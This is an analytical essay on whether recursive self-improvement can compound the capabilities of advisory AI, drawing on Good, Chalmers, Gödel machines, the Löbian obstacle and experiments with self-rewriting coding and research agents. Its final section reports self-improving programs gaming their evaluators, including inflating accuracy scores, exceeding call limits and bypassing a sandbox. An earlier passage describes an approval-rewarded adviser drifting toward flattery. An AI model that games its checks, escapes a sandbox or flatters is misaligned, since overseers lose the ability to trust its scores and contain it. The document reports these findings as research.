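# Whether recursive self-improvement can compound the capability of advisory AI systems

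## Advisory AI, self-improvement and what it means for gains to compound

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps produce a better version of itself, or a successor, which then helps produce the next. An advisory AI system produces recommendations, forecasts or analyses, and people decide whether to act on them. Gains compound when each one makes the next larger or easier to achieve. The question is whether gains in an advisory system, or in the process that builds it, could compound, and whether the system's advice would get better as a result.

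The statistician I. J. Good linked advisory AI with self-improvement early. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He thought such machines could make "useful political and economic suggestions", and would need to, because their existence would bring overpopulation and unemployment. He wanted a single one of these "futuristic oracles" under United Nations control, and guessed that it would all happen by 1978. Progress has been slower. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the policy institute RAND, reports that AI systems now automate significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

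### Advice and action

*Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, uses "oracle" for a superintelligent system that only answers questions and cannot act in the world. The entry also describes simpler question-answering machines, including the "Advisor", which gathers data from the real world and works out an answer to the informal question of what we ought to do. A "Question-Answerer" does similar work on a question it is given, and a "Predictor" turns a body of data into a probability distribution over future data.

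Advisory AI in the broad sense includes all three whenever people use the output to decide something, and it doesn't have to be superintelligent. If a ministry asks a language model whether to build up the country's grain reserves, the model is an advisory system. If the ministry also lets it buy the grain through the ministry's purchasing account, it becomes an acting system, although nothing inside the model has changed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested the name "oracle", contrasts oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue broad aims without waiting for commands.

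Some people doubt that advisory AI can be separated from agents. According to the wiki's summary, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that any oracle will be agent-like, because picking the few correct beliefs out of the many possible ones is already a kind of goal-seeking, and more computing power would serve that goal. *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, includes a version of this argument in which an oracle must, among other things, improve its own source code to reach superintelligent answers. This argument concerns how a very capable oracle would behave, and advisory AI can still be distinguished from agents by who takes the final action.

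A system that can only answer questions cannot train its own successor. Somebody or something has to write the code, run the experiments and pay for the chips, so an adviser that gets better through self-improvement will probably come from a development process that involves a great deal of action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly stresses that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computers, without any single program rewriting itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models the whole research and development system.

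### Good's argument and the step it assumes

The classic case for expecting an explosion comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that many authors date to 1965. Imagine a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it told them how to keep it under control. (The proviso is, in effect, a request for advice.)

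The argument assumes that a better machine is better at designing machines by enough to keep the process going. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also shows how it could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series would design a better one, as Good supposed, but if the first machine's intelligence were 100, no later machine's would exceed about 121.

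Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he leans towards the thesis because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He compares Alan Turing, who gave us the computer, with an average person, who would not have. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy leans towards diminishing returns, because machine design may resemble chess, where extra computation improves play less and less. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it rises only slightly faster than a straight line.

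Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adds evidence from other fields that research gets harder as the easier problems are solved. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Thorstad argues that better researchers will not escape this decline, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers.

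I don't think these arguments directly conflict. The Turing example compares two designers facing the same problem, while the fishing example concerns how the problem changes as people solve the easy parts. Both could be right, and we would then need to measure whether design ability rises faster than difficulty.

### When gains compound

Suppose an index of capability starts at 100, and every round of improvement uses the same number of researchers and chips and takes the same amount of time.

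| Pattern | Gain in each round | Index after each round | Growth in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated improvement | 10, 10, 10 | 110, 120, 130 | 10%, 9.1%, 8.3% |
| Compounding with a falling growth rate | 10, 10.5, 11 | 110, 120.5, 131.5 | 10%, 9.5%, 9.1% |
| Compounding with a rising growth rate | 10, 13.2, 17.7 | 110, 123.2, 140.9 | 10%, 12%, 14.4% |

Repeated improvement means the system keeps improving but gets no better at producing further gains. Compounding means an improvement makes the next one larger for the same resources, or equally large for fewer resources. Gains of 10, 10.5 and 11 from equal resources count as compounding, even though growth is slowing in percentage terms. Self-sustaining acceleration also requires the growth rate to rise while outside inputs stay fixed, a condition that economic models of the feedback loop define exactly.

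The word "accelerating" causes much confusion. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the number of points gained, from relative growth, the percentage gained. A system that starts at 100 points and grows by a steady 10% a round gains 10, 11 and then 12.1 points, so its growth accelerates only in absolute terms. Steady exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad notes that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

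The patterns in the table are also hard to tell apart early on. After three rounds, repeated improvement reaches 130 and slow compounding reaches 131.5, a difference that would be lost in the noise of most tests. After ten rounds, the three indices reach 200, 222.5 and about 953. An experiment that stops after two or three rounds can show that a system improved but provide little evidence of which pattern it was following.

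Whether gains compound also depends on the scale used to measure them. Chalmers points out that one can nearly always rescale a measure of intelligence so that an explosion on the old scale is no longer one on the new. On a logarithmic scale, for instance, growth of 10% a round becomes a series of equal steps. An index therefore has to track something people care about independently of the index, or "larger gains" will reflect only the choice of units.

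Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives a definition that partly addresses this. He compares a successor with the system that actually helped produce it, and asks whether the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. This comparison matters because a fixed score can become easier to reach without the next improvement becoming easier.

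Holding resources equal matters just as much. Sunehag points out that when more work goes in, improvements can arrive faster even if each comparable one takes more total work. One of his examples is the code-hosting service GitHub, which reported 7.38 billion saved code changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of that code becomes training material for new models. Anyone who looked only at model release dates could easily mistake such a speed-up for compounding.

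Sunehag reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for processes whose gains keep compounding from one generation to the next. Other authors require a change in the method of improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, holds that repeated optimization alone isn't enough, and concludes that existing studies do not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. It is clearer to use "recursive self-improvement" for the process and "compounding" for a property that the process may or may not have. Otherwise, every report of an AI system helping to build its successor seems to show that gains compound, even if it didn't examine whether they do.

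*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes testing for the property with a control that keeps the original improver while the rest of the system continues to improve. If the full system outperforms this control, revising the improver helped. Another control keeps the improver but withholds what it learned from earlier repairs, to measure how much that knowledge helps. Without comparisons like these, a rising score shows only that the system performs better, not whether changes to the improver contributed.

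### What a self-improving system needs

Whatever the design, a self-improving system needs five things:

- a part of itself that it can change;
- a source of proposed changes, which may be the system itself, a person or a random search;
- an evaluator, meaning whatever decides that a change is an improvement;
- resources to run trials, such as computing time and test problems;
- a way for the successor to inherit the gain, so that the next round starts from the improved version.

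In present-day systems, the part that can be changed is usually the base model or the scaffold. The base model is the trained neural network, whose abilities are stored in numerical weights that only further training alters. The scaffold is the program around it, which supplies prompts, tools, memory and checks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls the scaffold a "harness" and notes that an agent can inspect and edit its own. This makes the scaffold the easiest part for a system to rewrite, but the resulting gains are easy to misjudge. For example, a scaffold that lets the model try ten times and keeps the best answer may well score higher, though some or all of the gain comes from using more computation on each question.

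The evaluator might be a proof, a test suite, a benchmark, a human judge or a later event, and these vary widely in quality. Chen and colleagues rank the signals from strongest to weakest, starting with formal verifiers and ending with a model's assessment of its own work. They find that stronger signals go with more demonstrated self-improvement. Training a model on its own output works where someone can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but degrades the model where nobody can.

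Of the five requirements, this is the only one that is harder for an adviser to meet than for a coding agent. When a system proposes a change to software, a test suite can accept or reject it in minutes, and the system can try again a thousand times. But when a system advises the ministry to hold larger grain reserves, whether the advice was good depends on harvests and prices over several years. Even then, the ministry sees only one outcome and never learns what would have happened had it done the opposite.

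### From AI research to advice

So the main question has two parts. The first is whether the ability to do AI research compounds, and the second is whether gains in that ability transfer to the quality of advice.

Chalmers describes a general form of this split. He supposes a self-amplifying capacity G, such as programming ability, where more of G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G, and a second capacity H that people care about. If G explodes, H explodes only to the extent that the two are correlated. He calls the failure of such a correlation a "correlation obstacle". Programming ability might grow without matching growth in the ability to solve social problems or make peace. Intelligence, depending on how one measures it, might correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom.

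Chalmers defines a strict correlation, in which H rises at least in proportion to G, and a loose one, in which a large enough rise in G eventually carries H past any level you name. Under the loose version, advice can improve much more slowly than research ability. Suppose the quality of advice gains one point each time research ability doubles. Over ten rounds of the rising growth rate in the table, research ability goes from 100 to about 953, while advice gains a little over three points, which the ministry might hardly notice.

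Chalmers replies that it is enough for G to correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H, even if G doesn't correlate with H directly. AI researchers, human or artificial, don't have to be wise about grain policy to build a system that is. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and it is most likely how an advisory system would improve. But the builders still need a way to tell a wiser adviser from a merely more fluent one, so they face the same shortage of good evaluators.

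The two links may not be fully separate either. Chen and colleagues discuss an account by the AI company Anthropic in which AI systems execute much of the work in AI research, while the bottleneck is choosing which problems matter. Choosing a research direction is itself a strategic judgement with slow and ambiguous feedback. If AI systems stay weak at that kind of judgement, research ability may compound less than the coding results suggest, but better advice could in turn speed up research if they become good at it.

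Most of the evidence concerns one link at a time. Evidence from formal designs for self-improving programs, agents that rewrite their own code, AI research inside the laboratories and economic models of the feedback loop mainly bears on whether research ability compounds. Evidence from AI forecasters and tests of strategic advice mainly bears on whether advice gets better and how anyone would know. Proposals to rely on AI advisers for global strategy need both links to hold if they expect self-improvement to produce those advisers.

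## The Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself only after a proof

A mathematical proof is the strictest test a self-improving system could use to evaluate its changes. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves. According to the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, such machines in a sense formalize Good's remarks on an intelligence explosion.

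### How the machine works

The machine runs on a computer with a limited lifetime, counted in cycles. It receives inputs, including rewards, and produces outputs. Its initial software consists of a problem solver, which interacts with the environment and may be quite crude, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it and looks for better software.

The proof searcher works from axioms that the designers write into the program at the start. They describe:

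- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting;
- the environment, perhaps only as a set of probability distributions that might govern it;
- ordinary mathematics, including probability theory;
- the machine's initial state, including its own code;
- the utility function, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life.

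Including the code in its own axioms creates no infinite regress, since a program can print its own source code.

The searcher then runs many small programs that generate proofs and can also propose rewrites. Each line of a proof must be an axiom, the result of a rule of inference, or a record of the machine's current memory contents, so every finished proof is valid. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a proposed rewrite at a stated time gives higher utility than leaving the current program running. When it finds such a proof in time, it hands control to the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the axioms and the proof searcher itself.

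### A rewrite that passes and one that fails

Suppose the machine earns one point for each list of 500 numbers it adds up, and has a million cycles left. Its current routine reads every number twice and takes 1,000 cycles per list. A candidate rewrite reads every number once, takes 500 cycles per list, and removes the proof searcher. Any rewrite takes 10,000 cycles to install, and the hardware can't read more than one number per cycle.

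Switching now leaves 990,000 cycles, enough for 1,980 lists. Never switching gives at most 1,000. Switching later gives fewer than 1,980, because the machine runs the slower routine while it waits and no later routine can take fewer than 500 cycles per list. Every step follows from the axioms, so the rewrite passes. Schmidhuber gives a less tidy example, a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. He notes that the machine only has to prove which option has the higher utility, not calculate either one.

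Now suppose the machine earns a point whenever it correctly forecasts whether a district's grain harvest will fall short. On 100 past harvests, the current routine was right 60 times and a new one 70 times. Most engineers would install the new routine. The machine can record both scores as theorems, but it needs a theorem about future rewards before it can switch. Without an axiom that connects past scores to future rewards, it must keep the current routine.

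The designers could supply such an axiom. If it treats past and future harvests as independent draws from the same distribution, and every success rate as equally likely beforehand, the expected success rates are 71/102 and 61/102, or about 70% and 60%. The new routine could then pass, if its advantage outweighs the losses from switching and no better rewrite is worth waiting for. So the machine can handle uncertainty, as Schmidhuber insists, but only if somebody has already described that uncertainty. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls logical certainty an illusion because an agent that relies on proof must still assume a prior distribution over environments. If the climate is changing, the axiom about harvests is false, and the proof does not establish that the new routine is better.

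### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem covers any utility function that can be written formally and any consistent set of axioms. Once the machine has proved the theorem required for a rewrite, making that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. This is because leaving the current program running includes every rewrite the program might find later, so a rewrite with higher utility than leaving it running also has higher utility than waiting for any of those. The machine therefore can't make a small improvement that blocks a larger one it would have found.

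This guarantee applies to the rewrites the machine makes, but it doesn't ensure that the machine will make any before its lifetime ends. It also depends on the axioms being true, and consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world.

Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is hard to accept, because people often adopt improvements on evidence short of proof. His own earlier programs did too, using a "success-story algorithm" that undid any self-modification not followed by faster reward. He regards the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory, but the earlier method had already solved a complex task, and later agents that rewrite their own code also rely on testing.

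The theorem also doesn't establish whether gains compound. A faster proof searcher finds the next proof sooner, which counts as compounding, but the effect may be small. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-generating program a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programs are strings of bits, the searcher finds a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps after roughly a billion steps, and a 21-bit program that needs the same number after roughly two billion. Doubling the searcher's speed therefore lets it find programs only one bit longer in the same time. An optional extension spends half its time on programs that build on earlier successes, which could make later proofs much faster to find if they resemble the earlier ones.

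### The Löbian obstacle

The proof for the adding machine was easy partly because the rewrite removed the proof searcher. Recursive self-improvement needs rewrites that keep a proof searcher or install a better one. These rewrites run into a problem that *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose a parent program acts only when it has proved, in a formal theory T, that the action serves its goal. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The parent can prove that the successor will act only if T proves that the action serves the goal. To approve the successor, the parent must infer from this that the action will actually serve the goal. It can't check every action in advance, because a successor whose actions it could fully predict would hardly be smarter than the parent. It therefore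 needs a general principle that whatever T proves about such actions is true.

Löb's theorem rules this out. It shows that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T also proves φ itself. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, built to be equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves "if T proves L, then φ", and it proves that T proves L. So T proves φ.
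2. By assumption, if T proves φ, then φ. Together with step 1, this gives "if T proves L, then φ".
3. But that is L, and the reasoning so far can be carried out inside T. So T proves L, and therefore φ.

According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it already proves. If T could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

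The parent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. But each generation can then prove strictly less than the one before, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains, so this ability shrinks instead of compounding. An agent that starts three steps above some basic theory can approve three successors before it reaches that theory. Starting higher allows more successors, but still only a finite number.

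Schmidhuber's theorem still holds, because it concerns only rewrites that come with a proof. Such a proof must cover all the later self-changes that the rewrite leads to. Schmidhuber presents this requirement as a strength of the design, but the obstacle makes it look very hard to meet.

### Replies to the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want something like proof, rather than just tests of each successor, because risk accumulates. If every self-modification carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred modifications is about 63%. Proofs add no such risk at each step if the axioms are true. The argument applies best to changes inside a computer chip, whose behaviour is highly predictable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't present their logical agents as realistic.

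Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways around the obstacle. Weaver (2013) describes two of their constructions in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. In both, an endless series of agents can each justify activating the next without their deductive power falling below a set level. The constructions are awkward, and in one of them the agents' theory implies that standard set theory is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that the underlying puzzles are only partly solved, and that the right criterion for agents that reason with probabilities remains open.

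Another approach weakens the definition of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs and never believe contradictions, but don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in the resulting logic. This logic suits agents with imperfect information, though strong evidence justifies a rewrite less firmly than a proof does.

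*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a "heuristic estimator", which would revise its estimate of a quantity in response to new arguments, including ones that fall short of proof. If it trusted itself, it would raise its estimate on learning that a good argument for a higher one exists, before anyone produced the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, but nobody yet has a clear picture of how such an estimator would work.

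Probabilistic reasoning may be the most promising way around the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. These replies make it plausible that a system could reasonably approve its successor, but mostly by requiring less than the Gödel machine does.

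### An introspection threshold for language models

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) ask what a language model would need for sustained self-improvement. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. They propose that the corresponding threshold for self-improvement is introspection, meaning a program's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to change itself.

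The paper's formal model is a program that reads a complete description of its own code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the outcome and writes a successor. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. The paper's central conjecture is that, within this model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this architecture.

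Zhang and colleagues prove several results related to the conjecture. Such a program can become any program through some sequence of self-modifications. Conversely, a self-contained program that can direct changes to every part of itself must contain a description of itself and the means to read it. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement. If the evaluator checks proofs and the modifier searches for them, the design is equivalent to a Gödel machine, and the Gödel machine's optimality theorem applies to it.

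The first of these results is weaker than it may sound, because its proof searches through possible programs until it finds the desired one, using an evaluator that accepts every change. It shows that the system can reach a better program, but also that it can reach every worse one. The converse result concerns the power to change *everything*, and a system might improve for a long time without changing some of its parts.

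For evidence about real models, Zhang and colleagues reviewed existing studies and ran no new experiments. They found partial and unreliable self-knowledge, which they call "quasi-introspection". One study found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour, while another, covering 21 models, found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't show that current models have crossed the threshold. They also say that they have no single measure of where it lies, and that crossing it would not guarantee better performance.

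The result requires a self-contained system, which limits what we can infer from it about AI development. In a laboratory, engineers and software tools can give a model its own code, run the modified version and report the score. The paper accepts that no internal self-description is needed in that case, but it doesn't count the process as autonomous. Gains could still compound in such a process, whether the self-description is kept inside the model or outside it.

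### A Gödel machine as an adviser

Weaver has one encouraging result for advisers. He finds that it is harder for an agent to give a successor general permission to act than to approve a particular action the successor has judged acceptable. If the successor may only think, the harder problem becomes one his formal systems can handle. An adviser fits this description, as in the earlier grain example, where the ministry decides on each recommendation. Weaver suggests a similar limit for self-modification, which would restrict the parts of its code the machine may rewrite.

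The ministry's adviser would still need a utility function that defines good advice. If it earned reward whenever the minister approved of a recommendation, it might prove that a more flattering version of itself was an improvement. Rewarding it for preventing shortages at low cost would be better, but somebody would have to decide how much to spend to avoid a given amount of hunger, and over how many years. Schmidhuber stresses that the machine can change its utility function only if the change is better according to the current one. This would protect the original goal from corruption whether or not it was well chosen.

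The axioms would also have to describe the world outside the computer, including how the ministry responds to advice. If they were broad enough to allow for any computable environment, the program could probably prove very little from them about next year's harvest. Settling the size of the reserve would require a reliable theory of weather, prices and how ministers behave, and a ministry that had such a theory would have much less need of an adviser. Proof could still improve parts of the adviser, such as the speed of a database search or the accuracy of its arithmetic, because the axioms for those describe a computer. Better theorem provers would find such improvements sooner, but they wouldn't supply the missing facts about grain.

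## Agents that rewrite their own code: STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE²

Since 2023, several research groups have built agents that improve themselves by testing changes instead of proving they will help. Almost all of these agents run the same loop. A language model reads the agent's code and proposes a change to the scaffold, such as a clearer prompt, a new tool or a way to remember earlier mistakes. The loop runs the changed agent on a set of tasks, scores it, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. The base model usually stays the same. This loop can accept changes that a Gödel machine must reject for lack of proof, such as the harvest forecaster with the better record.

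A rising score alone doesn't show compounding, since an engineer whose skill never changes could also raise a program's score every week. To test for compounding, researchers can have the original agent and an improved version each work on the same starting program, with the same base model and the same amount of money, and then score the results on tasks that weren't used in the loop. If the improved version does better, the gains have compounded at least once; otherwise, the loop is producing only repeated improvement. Repeating the comparison with later versions would show whether the advantage keeps growing.

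Both agents need the same starting program because better programs are harder to improve. An agent that always edits its own latest version faces a harder task each round, so its gains can shrink even as it gets better at improving code.

### STOP and the strength of the base model

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) applied the loop to a short program they call an improver. The improver takes a piece of code and a scoring function, prompts a language model for better versions of the code, and returns the version with the highest score. Since the improver is also code, it can take itself as input. STOP scores each new improver by how well it improves solutions to ordinary tasks.

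The main task was to predict the labels of bit strings from noisy examples. Over one to three rounds of self-improvement, average performance on fresh puzzles rose with GPT-4 as the base model but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 often generated reasonable ideas but wrote faulty code for them, and the faulty improver was then used to write the next version.

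An improver that GPT-4 had refined on this puzzle also beat the original on five other tasks. It scored 75% on random logic formulas, compared with 21% for the original, but led by less than two points on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. Since an improver's job is to improve other programs, these results are some evidence that the refined version is better at it. But Zelikman and colleagues didn't compare how well the two improve an improver, and they warn that the one that does better on ordinary tasks may not be better at optimizing itself.

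### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied the loop to a complete coding agent. The first version's only tools were a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent read the logs of its test runs, proposed one new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The new agent then took a coding test. It joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

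An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The search can therefore return to agents that looked unpromising. This helped, because the line leading to the best agent included two agents that scored below their parents.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One new feature was an editor that could replace a single passage instead of a whole file. Another had the agent try a task several times and ask a model to choose the best attempt, so some of the gain comes from extra computation.

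Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it switched off. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row matters most for compounding, because it keeps the original improver while the agents it works on continue to change. That unchanged improver still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. The other 11 seem to depend on letting improved agents make the changes. Improved agents also made changes more reliably. In the full system, 51% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent made all the changes.

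The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence that an improvement made later improvements easier, but it doesn't show that this kept happening. A single early change, such as the better file editor, could have produced the whole difference between the two versions by making every later edit more reliable. Both versions ran for 80 iterations, but the improved agents may have used more computation for each change. Chance is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

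The gains carried over to other settings, but unevenly. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, against 19.0% for the original. The final Polyglot agent beat the original by only about one point with that model, 36.8% to 35.6%. An agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, while one that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. Gains transferred better between programming languages. An agent that evolved on Python tasks alone did about as well in other languages as one that evolved on all of them.

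The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses which agents to modify largely by their own scores. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses them by how well their descendants perform, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey. This makes sense if an agent that codes well can still produce weak descendants. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 56.7% for this successor on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 78.3% for a later system on a set of the same name. These systems run on different base models, so the higher score is weak evidence that the self-improvement method got better.

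### Hyperagents and a direct test of the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the coding benchmark probably also gets better at rewriting itself. This wouldn't hold for an adviser, because a system that gets better at judging how much grain to store, for example, won't necessarily get better at editing Python.

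In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence. A hyperagent contains one part that does the task and another that rewrites the whole program, including itself. One test task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 because its instructions for choosing improvements were designed for coding. After the researchers rewrote those instructions by hand, it reached 0.59. The hyperagent version reached 0.71 without such help. This task is about as close to advice as these systems come, although the predictions were scored against human reviewers' decisions, including their mistakes.

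Zhang and colleagues then tested how well improvers could improve other agents on a new task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. They gave each improver a starting agent and 50 attempts to produce better ones, without letting the improver revise itself, and recorded how much the best result gained on held-out tests. The original improver typically produced no gain. One that had evolved on paper review and robotics produced a gain of 0.62 from the same starting agent. Improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine customized for those two tasks also produced no gain on the mathematics task.

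This is very close to a proper swap of improvers, and the evolved one won clearly. Its margin is less impressive than it looks, because part of the 0.62 comes from fixing the format of the answers. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't use the required format, and the original improver usually failed to fix this. The comparison again equalized the number of attempts but not the cost.

A longer experiment was less encouraging. After 200 iterations in which they could keep revising themselves, hyperagents that started from the evolved version reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Starting from the evolved version had saved time, but the others nearly caught up. If its advantage had kept compounding, the gap should have widened, though the task may have left little room for that, since a grader designed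 by people scored 0.67. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

*FreeEvolve* (2026) reports that its agents learned from past attempts how to go about improving, and that this process got better with experience. The gains didn't depend on knowledge of one field. Together with the hyperagent results, this makes it plausible that skill at improving agents can itself improve, at least from a low starting point.

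### AIDE²

AIDE² works on agents that do AI research. Its developer, Weco AI, first reported on it on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a public score to raise and a fixed dollar budget that covers both the language model and the experiments. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if the new research agent's solutions do better on private data that the agent never sees. Because the budget is fixed, a new agent can't do better just by spending more.

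Over eight days without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop kept seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

The original research agent always built on its best solution so far and put its full history into most prompts. The final agent switches between five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and reads a short summary instead of the full history. On two of the tests, the summaries made prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run, which left more of the budget for trying solutions. The loop also kept some useless changes, including a rule meant to guard against lucky scores that never changed which solution the agent chose.

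Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. In each column, higher is better.

| Agent | Programming contests | Machine learning contests | Research code | Weather model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| After step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| After step 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

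The weather result is the most surprising, because the agents had to improve the code of a physics-based forecasting model and nothing in the run resembled that task. This is good evidence that the gains weren't confined to the tests used for selection. But most of the gains came by step 47. Later rewrites clearly helped on programming contests but made almost no difference elsewhere. Compounding would more naturally produce larger gains from later rewrites, although the falling returns could also mean that the easy improvements had run out.

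Weco calls the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. However, Weco's production agent, not the improved agents, did the editing in every round, and it ran on a stronger base model than the research agents did. In this respect AIDE² resembles the engineer whose skill never changes, and the eight-day run is a case of repeated improvement.

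Srikanth and colleagues recognized this and ran what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three new runs of 50 steps, and the production agent in charge of three others. All six runs started from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, which might mean it was faster. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say more runs would be too expensive.

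This is the right experiment, but it was too small. If final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, Weco would need about 16 runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01, and it had three. The benchmark may also have left little room for improvement. The eight-day run had finished at 0.778, almost the same level, so even a much better improver might not have scored noticeably higher.

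### Gaming the evaluator

Each of these loops keeps changes that score well, including those that exploit a flaw in the scoring. In an early version of STOP, a rewritten program returned its predictions in an unexpected shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1000%. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce limits on the number of calls to the model, programs that exceeded the limits scored higher, so the loop favoured them. GPT-4 also wrote code that bypassed a sandbox in 0.42% of 10,000 proposed improvements.

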